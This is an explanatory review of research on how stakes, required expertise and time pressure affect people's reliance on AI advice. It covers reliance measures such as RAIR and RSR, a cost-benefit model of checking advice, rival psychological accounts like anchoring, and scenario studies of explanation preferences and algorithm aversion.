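# How stakes, required expertise and time pressure affect people's reliance on AI advice

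## Reliance on AI advice and how it is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Developers have introduced such systems in healthcare, finance, criminal justice and hiring, where safety, ethical and legal concerns often rule out full automation. This works well only if the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones, but people often accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. How often they make each mistake may depend on features of the decision, such as its stakes, the professional knowledge it requires and the time available.

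Stakes are the size of a decision's consequences, required expertise is the professional knowledge the decision needs, and time pressure is a time limit, a visible timer or a workload that penalises slow decisions. For example, a doctor may read a chest scan on which software has labelled a lung shadow harmless. The stakes are high if the patient is awaiting treatment, because missing a tumour could be fatal, and low if the scan is for a teaching archive, where a wrong label can be corrected. Telling a tumour from an old scar takes years of training, whereas almost anyone can check whether the image is blurred. The doctor may have a quiet afternoon to read the scan, or two minutes in a busy emergency department. In hospitals the three factors tend to rise together, so researchers have to vary them separately to measure the effect of each.

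### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on an AI's advice. It is a behaviour that an observer can record, for example by noting whether a doctor signs off the software's reading of a scan. Trust is an attitude. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) adopt the definition from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on automation, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance and trust don't always match, since a doctor who distrusts the software may still follow it on a hard scan because she has nothing better to go on, and one who trusts it may overrule it when it has plainly made a mistake.

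Trust questionnaires are a weak substitute for counting how often people follow AI advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust scale and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments from 2020 to 2025 that measured reliance through behaviour, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

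Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following AI advice if and only if it is correct (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). Schemmer and colleagues use the term more strictly, for cases where the person with the AI is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. By that standard, a doctor could handle most advice sensibly and still fall short if the software alone is more accurate than she is with its help.

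### Advice-first and decide-first procedures

Experimenters show AI advice either with the task or after the person has made an initial decision. In an advice-first procedure, a doctor reading a scan sees the software's reading alongside it and answers once. In a decide-first procedure, she gives her own reading first, then sees the software's and may revise hers. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) used both procedures in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, calling them "AI-before" and "AI-after".

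An advice-first record holds only the advice and the final answer. If the software and the doctor both answer "harmless", she may have deferred to it, or she may have recognised the scar before she looked at the software's label. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) argue in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that without a measure of what people do unaided, reliance can't be distinguished from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether wrong advice led a competent person into an error or that person would have made the same error alone.

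Decide-first has become the usual design. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it and 4 used advice-first, with some using both. Making a first decision changes how people treat the advice that follows. Swaroop and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which deciding first reduced overreliance, but they caution that people who have already put effort into an answer may also pay less attention to good advice. They describe advice-first as very common in practice. Reliance rates from decide-first experiments may therefore understate how readily people follow a recommendation that is on the screen from the start.

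In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), participants diagnosed the same 40 images in two rounds, first without any AI and later, in a different order, with its recommendations. This design records an unaided answer without making people commit to it just before they see the advice. But people do not always give the same answer twice, so some of the changes between rounds may have nothing to do with the AI.

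### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Once the first answer is recorded, each case has three parts (first answer, advice and final answer). Each part is either right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe how the older, "traditional" view labels all eight, while Schemmer and colleagues use only four.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional label | Use in RAIR and RSR |
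|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | raises RAIR |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | lowers RAIR |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | raises RSR |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | lowers RSR |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | left out |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | left out |
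| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | left out |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the last four rows because the AI there merely confirms what the person already thought. If all three answers match, no record can show whose judgment the person relied on. From the other four rows they build two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

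RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose the doctor reads 40 scans, each with or without a tumour. On 10 scans, her first answer is wrong and the software's is right. She switches to the software's answer on 6 of these, so her RAIR is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. On another 10, her first answer is right and the software's is wrong. She keeps her answer on 4 of these, so her RSR is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. On the remaining 20, her first answer matches the software's (both are right on 15 and wrong on 5), and she never changes it.

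*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the ideal is 1 on both ratios, which means people rely on the AI whenever only the AI is right and on themselves whenever only they are right. Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach this ideal, since some AI errors are random and have no pattern for a person to notice.

The two ratios have to be read together. A doctor who adopts every recommendation has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a doctor who ignores them all has the reverse. The doctor with an RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.4 switched to the software's answer on 6 of the 10 scans where it was right and on 6 of the 10 where it was wrong, which is no better than switching at random. When a task has only two possible answers, ratios that add up to 1 mean that the person did not tell good advice from bad, and only a sum above 1 is evidence that they did.

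In the experiment that introduced RAIR and RSR, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who received advice without explanations had an RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants kept their first answer in about 70% of the cases where they should have changed it and in 72% of the cases where they should not, which looks more like stubbornness.

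People also relied too little on AI advice in a larger analysis, though they were somewhat better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and they kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so people had more chances to gain from its advice than to be misled by it. On these figures, they missed a correction in roughly 14 of every 100 cases and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in fewer than 3.

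### Different measures of overreliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking the AI as a decision in which people weigh drawbacks against benefits. It describes overreliance as the most frequent error in experiments of this type, whereas Berger and colleagues conclude that people generally rely on AI too little. The tasks differ, but the disagreement may also come partly from the different ways researchers calculate overreliance.

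Vasconcelos and colleagues measure overreliance as how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong. Johnson counts every wrong final answer among the cases where the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where a person gives up a correct first answer for wrong advice. The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review divides the number of these cases by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right, but the review's table of outcomes uses the broader definition. Other common measures do not depend on correctness. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer.

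Applied to the doctor and her 40 scans, the formulas give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers when the AI is wrong | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Correct first answers given up, out of cases where only the person was right | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Correct first answers given up, out of all initial disagreements | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Agreement fraction | 32 of 40 | 80% |
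| Switch fraction | 12 of 20 | 60% |

The first three rows are all overreliance rates for one doctor on one set of scans. Readers therefore cannot compare raw rates from different experiments unless the formulas match.

Studies that use the same formula for overreliance can still measure different things. When a task has only two possible answers and the AI is wrong, any wrong final answer matches the AI's. With more than two, a person can ignore the AI and choose a different wrong answer, which counts as overreliance if the rule is "any wrong answer" but not if it is "same answer as the AI". Swaroop and colleagues gave participants a choice of five medicines, two of them correct and one of those better than the other. They counted an answer as overreliance if it matched a wrong or suboptimal AI recommendation. The AI recommended a wrong medicine about as often as a suboptimal one, so in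 around half of the opportunities to overrely, following the AI still earned half marks.

Task difficulty also affects the figures. Johnson calculated the share of wrong answers on cases where the AI was wrong, and did so for the round without advice as well. Because people can get these cases wrong without seeing any advice, the rate partly measures how hard the task is. A novice will therefore tend to have a higher rate than a specialist who treats the advice in exactly the same way.

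Campagner et al. (2026) list several more formulas, including the share of correct advice that people agree with and the ratio of correct to incorrect disagreements. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports one overall figure for appropriate reliance and splits it into following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The split is useful because explanations raised the overall figure by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%). The safest evidence comes from comparisons within one experiment, where two groups face the same cases and researchers apply the same formula to both.

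All of these measures need a right answer to check against. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied the ideas of overreliance and underreliance to advice from large language models in an experiment with 400 participants. But much of what people now ask such models has no right answer to check against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, where a researcher can record whether someone followed the recommendation but may have no objective standard for whether they should have.

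### Whose expertise and whose stakes

Required expertise is the knowledge needed to make a decision well, regardless of how much the participant has. Reading a lung scan requires a radiologist's knowledge, whoever is looking at it. Researchers can vary required expertise by comparing lung scans with film reviews, or vary participants' expertise by giving the same scans to radiologists and students. Finding how one affects reliance does not establish how the other does.

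Many experiments give tasks that require expertise to people who lack it. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed experiments mostly from 2018 to 2021 and found that many of the tasks needed professional knowledge but the participants were seldom experts. Experts were still rare in Raees and Papangelis's later review, where 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. An experiment on medical decisions may therefore record what untrained people do with medical material. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing tasks whose instructions supply all the knowledge needed, such as prescribing medicine to aliens by a printed set of rules, but Lai and colleagues warn that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones. They also found that required expertise and risk often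 go together, so comparing medicine with leisure usually changes both.

Stakes, too, can be either described in a story or borne by the participant. A participant who reads that a patient will die after a wrong diagnosis faces high stakes only in the story if their pay is fixed. A bonus that depends on accuracy gives them something to lose, though usually not much. Johnson raised both kinds of stakes together. One group read that an invented disease was life-threatening and stood to lose a larger bonus, while the other read that it was mild and had less to lose. Any difference between the groups could come from the story, the money or both. Neither a story nor a small bonus reproduces the position of a practising doctor, who can be held legally and ethically accountable for a decision even though the heaviest consequences fall on the patient.

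## What the three variables should do in theory

When AI software labels a lung shadow harmless, a doctor can accept the label or spend time checking it against the scan. One theory is that she weighs the effort of checking against the harm a mistake would do. Stakes, expertise and time pressure should then affect her reliance by changing how hard checking is or how much it achieves. Other psychological theories explain overreliance differently, and some lead to opposite predictions.

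### The cost-benefit account

Vasconcelos and colleagues, who proposed this account, see overreliance as partly a choice, so it should fall when checking gets easier or a right answer becomes more valuable. For example, they point out that people rarely accept an automatically suggested reply when writing an important email to their boss.

Five experiments with 731 online participants tested the account. Each participant looked for the true exit of a maze among four candidates, and a simulated AI recommended one. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted line tracing the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who checked the line could find the mistake.

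The first experiment varied task difficulty by having 340 participants solve mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Without explanations, participants overrelied on the AI more for medium mazes than for small ones. The highlighted line made no detectable difference for small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance for the largest. This fits the account, because a person can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can follow the line, but on a large maze the line saves a lot of searching.

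The next two experiments varied the explanation. When 170 new participants received the route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), they overrelied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people with no explanation. Another version turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but the group was too small to show that overreliance would always disappear.

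In the fourth experiment, 114 participants solved the largest mazes, earning $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. They overrelied less at the higher rate. The estimated effect was 0.93 on the scale of the statistical model (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), compared with 2.47 for adding the highlighted line. Making errors easier to see therefore reduced overreliance more than raising pay fiftyfold did. Because each participant experienced both rates, the higher one may have felt more valuable than it would have on its own.

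In the last experiment, 76 participants chose between a recommendation alone for 100 credits and a recommendation with an explanation for fewer credits. When the explanation was a highlighted line, they gave up about 17 more credits for it on medium mazes than on small ones. They also gave up about 19 more credits for the line than for written directions. A hundred credits were worth at most $0.10, so these differences were worth at most about two cents per maze.

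The account has weaker support outside mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues first ran two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because the effects looked small. They suspect that even the long passages were too easy to skim. Also, anyone who traces a maze route carefully will discover whether it is right, but many professional decisions can't be checked this way, as when a doctor studies a shadow on a scan for an hour and still misreads it.

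### A simple model of when checking pays

A model of professional decisions therefore has to allow for checks that fail, or that make a right answer wrong. The following one is this report's own simplification. It assumes that a person who does not check simply accepts the advice. Checking pays if

L × [(1 − a)d − a f] > c

where

- L is the loss from a wrong decision
- a is the AI's accuracy
- d is the chance that checking corrects an AI error
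- f is the chance that checking overturns correct advice
- c is the cost of the time and effort.

The AI is right in a share a of cases and wrong in the remaining 1 − a. Checking corrects a fraction d of the wrong answers but changes a fraction f of the right answers to wrong ones. The bracket is the share of cases corrected minus the share made wrong, which is the net reduction in the chance of a wrong decision.

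Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a check costs $0.10. For a generalist who corrects half of the AI's errors and overturns a tenth of its correct advice, the bracket is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02. Checking pays for her if 0.02 × L exceeds $0.10, so the loss L has to be above $5. The table compares her with an expert and a novice. Without checking, all three would make 20 errors per 100 decisions.

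| Person | d | f | Errors per 100 decisions with checking | Checking pays above | If time is five times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.1 | 18 | $5 | $25 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.6 | about $0.61 | about $3.05 |
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.1 | 24 | never | never |

Checking is never worthwhile for the novice, however high the stakes. In 100 decisions she corrects 4 errors but creates 8, so higher stakes make her checking more harmful.

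Checking can help only if d ÷ f is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person has to be more than 4 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to overturn a right one. At 95% accuracy, that ratio has to be more than 19. The generalist should stop checking altogether at that accuracy, and the expert's threshold rises from $0.61 to about $3.85.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derived a rule of the same form. In their model, a person accepts the AI's advice if

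P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort of solving the task, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If P_H is the person's accuracy after checking, this is the same inequality, with γ + β as L and λ as c. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone may therefore reasonably accept advice that is right 75% of the time, if the effort is large enough relative to the stakes. Higher stakes narrow this gap, but it closes completely only when effort costs nothing.

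Holstein and colleagues then used bonuses to try to offset the effort of working independently. They gave 180 participants five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. One group earned £0.06 per correct label. Another earned £0.03, plus £0.03 if they chose to solve the image themselves and got it right. A third earned £0.03, plus £0.06 for solving images on which the AI's confidence was low. The share of recommendations that people accepted without attempting the task was 50.5% in the first group, 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third. Accuracy was similar in all three (64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%). Many people collected the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer, so the bonuses evidently changed which option people chose more than they changed people's judgment.

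### Predictions for stakes, time pressure and expertise

In the simple model, higher stakes increase checking only among people who can check usefully and don't already do so. If the loss from an error rises from $2 to $10, the generalist should start checking. The expert should have been checking already, and the novice still should not. An experiment that raises the stakes and finds no change in reliance may therefore have recruited people who always check or people who have no useful way to check.

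Time pressure should reduce checking by making each minute more valuable. With a loss of $10, both the generalist and the expert should check at the lower value of time, but only the expert should when a minute is worth five times as much. With a loss of $2, the generalist should not check at either value, so time pressure should change only the expert's behaviour. A hurried check may also catch fewer errors. If the generalist's d fell from 0.5 to 0.4, checking would no longer reduce her errors, so no increase in stakes would make it worthwhile.

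A person's expertise makes checking worthwhile by raising d and lowering f. In the model, the effect of the expertise that a decision requires depends on who is deciding. A layperson is worse at checking advice about lung scans than advice about film reviews, so she should accept more of the advice about scans, whereas a radiologist may be better at checking advice about scans.

More checking may improve decisions only slightly. Per 100 decisions, the generalist's checking cuts her cases of overreliance from 20 to 10 but adds 8 cases of underreliance. An experiment could therefore find a large fall in overreliance but almost no gain in accuracy. People also act on beliefs about the AI and themselves that may be wrong. A novice who overestimates her own skill will check more as the stakes rise and do worse as a result.

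Advice can also lead people to stop looking for information. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analysed a decision-maker who receives advice, knows exactly how reliable it is, and then chooses how much more information to buy. They prove that advice never makes the final decision worse on average if the situation has only two possible states, such as tumour or no tumour. With three possible states, advice can make the decision worse on average.

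In their example, a treatment greatly helps severe patients (10% of cases), slightly helps low-risk patients (30%) and harms the remaining 60%. Without advice, the decision-maker runs tests before choosing. Advice can make her confident enough to skip tests that would have improved her choice. Skipping them may still be sensible, since it saves the cost of the tests, but the patient gets a worse decision. Worse decisions after AI advice therefore don't by themselves show that people reasoned badly.

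### Rival psychological accounts

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates leaned towards the number the wheel had landed on. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) attribute some anchoring effects to insufficient adjustment, in which people move away from the anchor but stop as soon as they reach a plausible value. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies this idea to AI advice, treating the recommendation as the anchor and lack of time as one reason people stop adjusting early.

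The evidence that time pressure strengthens anchoring is mixed. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, asked people to predict when a bus would leave, and in some rounds deducted points for slow answers, for errors or for both. In the experiment that supplied an anchor, participants moved 44.4% of the way from the anchor to the correct answer when only errors were penalized, and 24.5% when only slow answers were. If people adjust less because taking longer is penalized, anchoring may itself result from weighing the benefit of a more accurate answer against the time it takes.

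Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no effect of time on anchoring in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, a time limit cut the median time spent on a task about river lengths from 266 to 124 seconds, but the anchors influenced both groups about equally. Two of the other studies used unusual response formats and did not produce the normal anchoring effect, so they are weak tests of whether time pressure strengthens it. The replication record in FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* also lists two attempts to repeat parts of Epley and Gilovich's work, of which one failed and the other had mixed results.

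The results may conflict because the incentives differed. Lieder and colleagues charged participants for time and rewarded accuracy, whereas Röseler and colleagues imposed time limits and paid nothing for accuracy. Neither study used AI advice, which is usually informative, unlike a number on a wheel, so staying close to it can be good judgment.

People may also follow advice to share the blame for a bad outcome. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, and then offered them advice. Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as sharing responsibility when errors were risky. On this account, higher stakes make people more likely to follow an AI, even when it is wrong. Johnson suggests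 that sharing responsibility in a similar way may be one reason participants overrelied more when the stakes were higher.

However, a desire for accuracy alone could also explain Harvey and Fischer's result. A second opinion often improves a judgment but takes effort to consider, so people might make more of that effort on important questions. Johnson's result is harder to fit into the simple model, in which checking advice can't increase overreliance and leaves it unchanged if the check catches no errors.

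Stress may also narrow attention. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that strong emotion reduces the range of information people use. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, he thought this could help on tasks with irrelevant distractions and hurt on tasks that require many pieces of information. Swaroop and colleagues cite such narrowing as one reason decisions suffer under time pressure. A stressed doctor might look only at the software's label and miss the details of the scan, or focus on the scan and miss the software's warning. The theory therefore predicts overreliance or underreliance, depending on what she focuses on.

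Researchers disagree about why attention narrows. *Myths of trauma memory* (2024) describes one view in which emotional arousal narrows attention, and another in which a striking sight both draws attention and causes the emotion. *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress* (2024) discusses experiments in which distractions affected stressed people less. Some researchers suspect that these people chose to answer sooner, which left less time for distractions to affect them. That explanation is close to the cost-benefit account.

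### Observations that would separate the accounts

Several of the accounts predict that overreliance rises under time pressure, so finding such a rise would not show which of them is right. Their predictions about stakes differ more clearly.

| Account | Higher stakes, ample time | Less time, same stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | more checking where it helps | less checking |
| Anchoring with insufficient adjustment | no change, unless people adjust more when errors are costly | answers closer to the advice |
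| Passing on responsibility | more following of both right and wrong advice | no clear prediction |
| Narrowed attention | less information used, if the stakes cause stress | less information used |

The most direct test is to record how much a doctor checks. An experimenter could hide the patient's history, earlier scans and test results behind buttons and count how many the doctor opens. If she has plenty of time and the stakes rise, the cost-benefit account predicts that she will open more, provided they help her. She should open fewer if stress narrows her attention.

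RAIR and RSR can help identify people who are passing on responsibility. If higher stakes lead people to check advice usefully, they should get better at telling right advice from wrong, and the sum of the two ratios should rise. If people merely defer more, RAIR should rise while RSR falls. A stronger test would keep the advice and the penalty for errors the same but vary who is responsible for the outcome. If people follow the AI more only when they can share the blame with it, accuracy can't be their only concern.

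To test for anchoring, researchers could show people a recommendation they know a computer chose at random. A random recommendation gives them no reason to change their answer, so any shift towards it would count against a purely cost-benefit explanation. If the shift were larger under a deadline but smaller when people were paid more for accuracy, that would support Lieder and colleagues' view that anchoring depends on the costs of time and error.

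Researchers could test whether stress narrows attention by moving the recommendation from the centre of the screen to the edge while keeping reading time and payment the same. If stressed people then overlooked the advice instead of the scan, the position of the advice would explain their behaviour better than its value.

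## Comparing decision contexts through written scenarios

A written scenario, also called a vignette, is a short description of a situation that participants imagine themselves in or judge. Researchers use scenarios to study decisions in situations they could not ethically create, such as an AI system telling a healthy volunteer that her heart is in danger. Scenarios are also cheap, and hundreds of people can read the same words. Their main weakness is that changing the story usually changes several things at once. A medical story differs from a film story in stakes and required expertise, but also in how urgent it feels and whether people think a computer should be involved at all.

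### Six stories about AI decisions

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) used a single survey to compare scenarios in which an AI system makes a decision or prediction about a person and then explains it. They chose scenarios that differed in stakes, required expertise and urgency, which they called "high-stakes", "professional" and "timely".

The stories covered loans, driving, medicine and films. The loan and driving stories contained only bad news. In the loan story, a bank's AI turns down an applicant, such as a 67-year-old retiree who wants to renovate her home. In the driving story, an app predicts that the user will arrive 20 minutes later than usual. The medical and film stories each had a favourable and an unfavourable version. In the unfavourable medical version, the AI warns of a high risk of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow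 to the heart). The film versions differed in whether the AI's recommendation was welcome.

The researchers collected the data in three rounds between January and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They recruited 839 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and reserved one round for people aged 55 or older. After removing incomplete responses and those from people who had barely touched the ranking questions, they analysed 698 responses. Each participant read one of the six scenarios, chosen at random. This makes the six groups similar on average, so differences between their answers should come from the scenarios, though it can't show which part of a scenario caused them.

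Participants first rated the scenario on the three properties. They also rated from 1 to 5 whether they felt a need to investigate the reasons for the decision (motivation), had enough time to do so (opportunity) and knew enough to understand the information (ability). They then ranked six explanations of the same decision.

| Explanation | Compares the person with | Causes given | Simplified example for a refused loan |
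|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | nobody | all | Your income, job status, credit score and savings led to the refusal. |
| Counterfactual | a hypothetical version of themselves | few | With a job, you would have got the loan. |
| Contrastive, other person | someone with the opposite outcome | few | You have no job, but an applicant who got a loan had one. |
| Contrastive, over time | their own past, when the outcome was the opposite | few | You have no job, but you had one when you last got a loan. |
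| Brief case-based | people with the same outcome | few | Another applicant without a job also failed to get a loan. |
| Full case-based | people with the same outcome | all | An applicant with your income, job status, credit score and savings also failed to get a loan. |

The second, third and fourth rows are contrastive explanations in the broad sense, because they explain why one outcome occurred rather than another. Participants ranked all six explanations by overall preference and by how sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy they were.

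### How the stories changed people's perceptions

The ratings of the three properties served as a manipulation check, which tests whether participants perceived the differences the experimenter meant to create. Participants did perceive them, rating the refused loan, the unfavourable medical result and the driving delay as higher-stakes and more time-critical than either film scenario, and both medical scenarios as more professional than the film ones. All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

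The scenarios also affected how people felt about examining the decision. Those who read about the refused loan or the unfavourable medical result felt more need to investigate the reasons than those who read about films. People who read a medical scenario felt less able to make sense of the information than those who read almost any other. Those who read the driving scenario were more likely to feel they had too little time to think.

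These answers fit the cost-benefit account of reliance. People could recognise from a paragraph of text that an error would have serious consequences, that they might not catch it or that time was short. But people who feel a need to investigate may still not do so, and the survey gave participants nothing to investigate.

The result for ability also needs careful interpretation, because all six groups found the information in the explanations manageable, with average ratings above 3.5 out of 5. People given a medical scenario said they lacked the relevant knowledge, but they could still follow a sentence about cholesterol and blood pressure, which is quite different from trying to read a lung scan as a layperson.

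### Preferred explanations

Across all scenarios together, participants ranked complete explanations highest on every criterion and brief case-based ones lowest. The order changed from story to story:

- For the refused loan, counterfactual explanations and comparisons with another person were the most popular, and complete explanations were less popular than elsewhere.
- For the unfavourable medical result, comparisons with another person did about as well as complete explanations.
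- For the driving delay, comparisons with the user's own past did about as well as complete explanations.

Stakes and urgency may have little to do with these differences. The most popular explanation in each scenario may have been the one that answered the obvious question. The driving app announced a delay relative to the user's usual arrival time, so the user would naturally wonder what was different that day, and a comparison with a normal, snow-free journey answers that. Someone who has just been refused a loan would naturally want to know what would have got it approved, which is the information a counterfactual explanation gives.

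Participants' written comments suggest that their prior beliefs also influenced them. In 135 responses, people mentioned particular facts that they considered important or irrelevant. Browsing history came up 53 times in the two film scenarios, and employment and income came up 17 times each in the loan scenario, where one person wrote that "income matters". Blood pressure came up only five times in the two medical scenarios. Ahn and Alikhani infer that people favour explanations that fit their prior beliefs, mainly in areas where they need little professional knowledge. If so, people may favour an explanation because it matches a mistaken belief they already hold.

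The paper is inconsistent about contrastive explanations. According to its results section, comparisons over time are particularly suitable for highly time-sensitive situations, and contrastive explanations were useful for the loan, where the applicant either wins or loses. But its discussion section lists time-sensitive situations and win-or-lose outcomes as cases where contrastive explanations were less effective. The rankings support the results section, at least for the loan, where the two most popular explanations were both contrastive.

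The paper's statistical models link comparisons over time with a higher preference in the unfavourable film scenario (a standardised coefficient of 0.12) and with a lower rating for detail in the favourable medical one (−0.11). Both links are weak and neither concerns driving, so designers cannot draw a reliable rule from the study about contrastive explanations for people in a hurry.

### Effects that the six scenarios cannot separate

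Participants rated the same three scenarios as both higher-stakes and more time-critical than the film scenarios. If readers of the loan story felt more need to investigate than readers of the film story, the reason could be the size of the consequences, the urgency or both. It could also be the unfavourable outcome, which all three stories had. People may want reasons for a refusal more than for an approval, even when the same amount of money is involved.

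Statistical adjustment would not solve this problem, because people's ratings of the three properties may not be independent. The retiree's loan example mentions no deadline, yet participants rated the loan scenario as more time-critical than a film recommendation. Perhaps they assumed that anything important is also urgent. If one impression of seriousness drives several ratings, researchers can't tell from those ratings which property mattered.

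The survey's comparison between the unfavourable medical result and the refused loan comes closest to isolating required expertise. Participants rated both scenarios higher than the film scenarios for stakes and urgency, but a difference in professional knowledge is reported only for the medical one. However, the two scenarios also differ in subject, the kind of personal data involved and what the person could do next.

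The scenarios described urgency, but participants had no deadline themselves. They took a median of 11.6 minutes to complete the whole survey, and someone who read about a late arrival could take as long as they wanted to weigh the six explanations. Experiments with imposed time limits differ because they test what people do when they can't finish thinking.

The survey did not measure reliance either. Participants imagined receiving a decision that an AI had already made, with no recommendation to accept or reject. They were also told that the system was reliable and accurate, so they had no wrong advice to detect and the survey could not measure overreliance. One ranking concerned trust, defined as increased willingness to act on an AI's recommendations, but participants only ranked explanations and did not act on any recommendations. Testing whether a well-liked explanation helps someone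 catch an error would require behavioural experiments.

Rankings also don't measure how much people want an explanation. Every participant had to place six explanations in order, so each scenario has one first place and one last place, whatever the stakes. The survey can show that loan applicants prefer counterfactual explanations to complete ones, but it can't show whether people facing a serious decision want an explanation more than people choosing a film.

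### Described severity and the choice of adviser

In other scenario studies, people choose between a human and an algorithm, which is closer to reliance. Much of this work concerns algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human even when an algorithm performs better. Such a choice resembles underreliance, but people make it before seeing any advice, so an experimenter can conclude that someone chose the less accurate adviser but not that they rejected a correct recommendation.

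In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarised six experiments with over 56,000 participants, which they published in full as "Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion". People relied on algorithms more for tasks with minor consequences, tasks they had used algorithms for before, and objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts rather than opinion or intuition. The research focused on objectivity.

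*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which people rated, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust either a human expert or an algorithm with each of 26 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. People trusted the human more in 77% of the tasks. Comparing ratings across tasks can reveal a pattern but not its cause, because the tasks differ in several ways at once. For example, piloting a plane has more serious consequences than recommending music, but it is also less subjective and less familiar to most people.

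Two of the other experiments show how much a task's objectivity alone can matter. In one, real advertisements offered financial or dating advice from a human or an algorithm. About 1.8% of people clicked on the human financial adviser and 1.6% on the algorithm, but for dating the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. In the other, participants received an algorithm's prediction of a stock index. Castelo and colleagues told some of them that stock prices depend on numerical indicators and others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. The gap was smaller, at 0.40 and 0.36, when participants had first read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions. All participants had the same task, so the description must have caused the difference. Comparing medical scans with dating, for example,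 therefore mixes the effect of stakes with an effect of objectivity that could be just as large.

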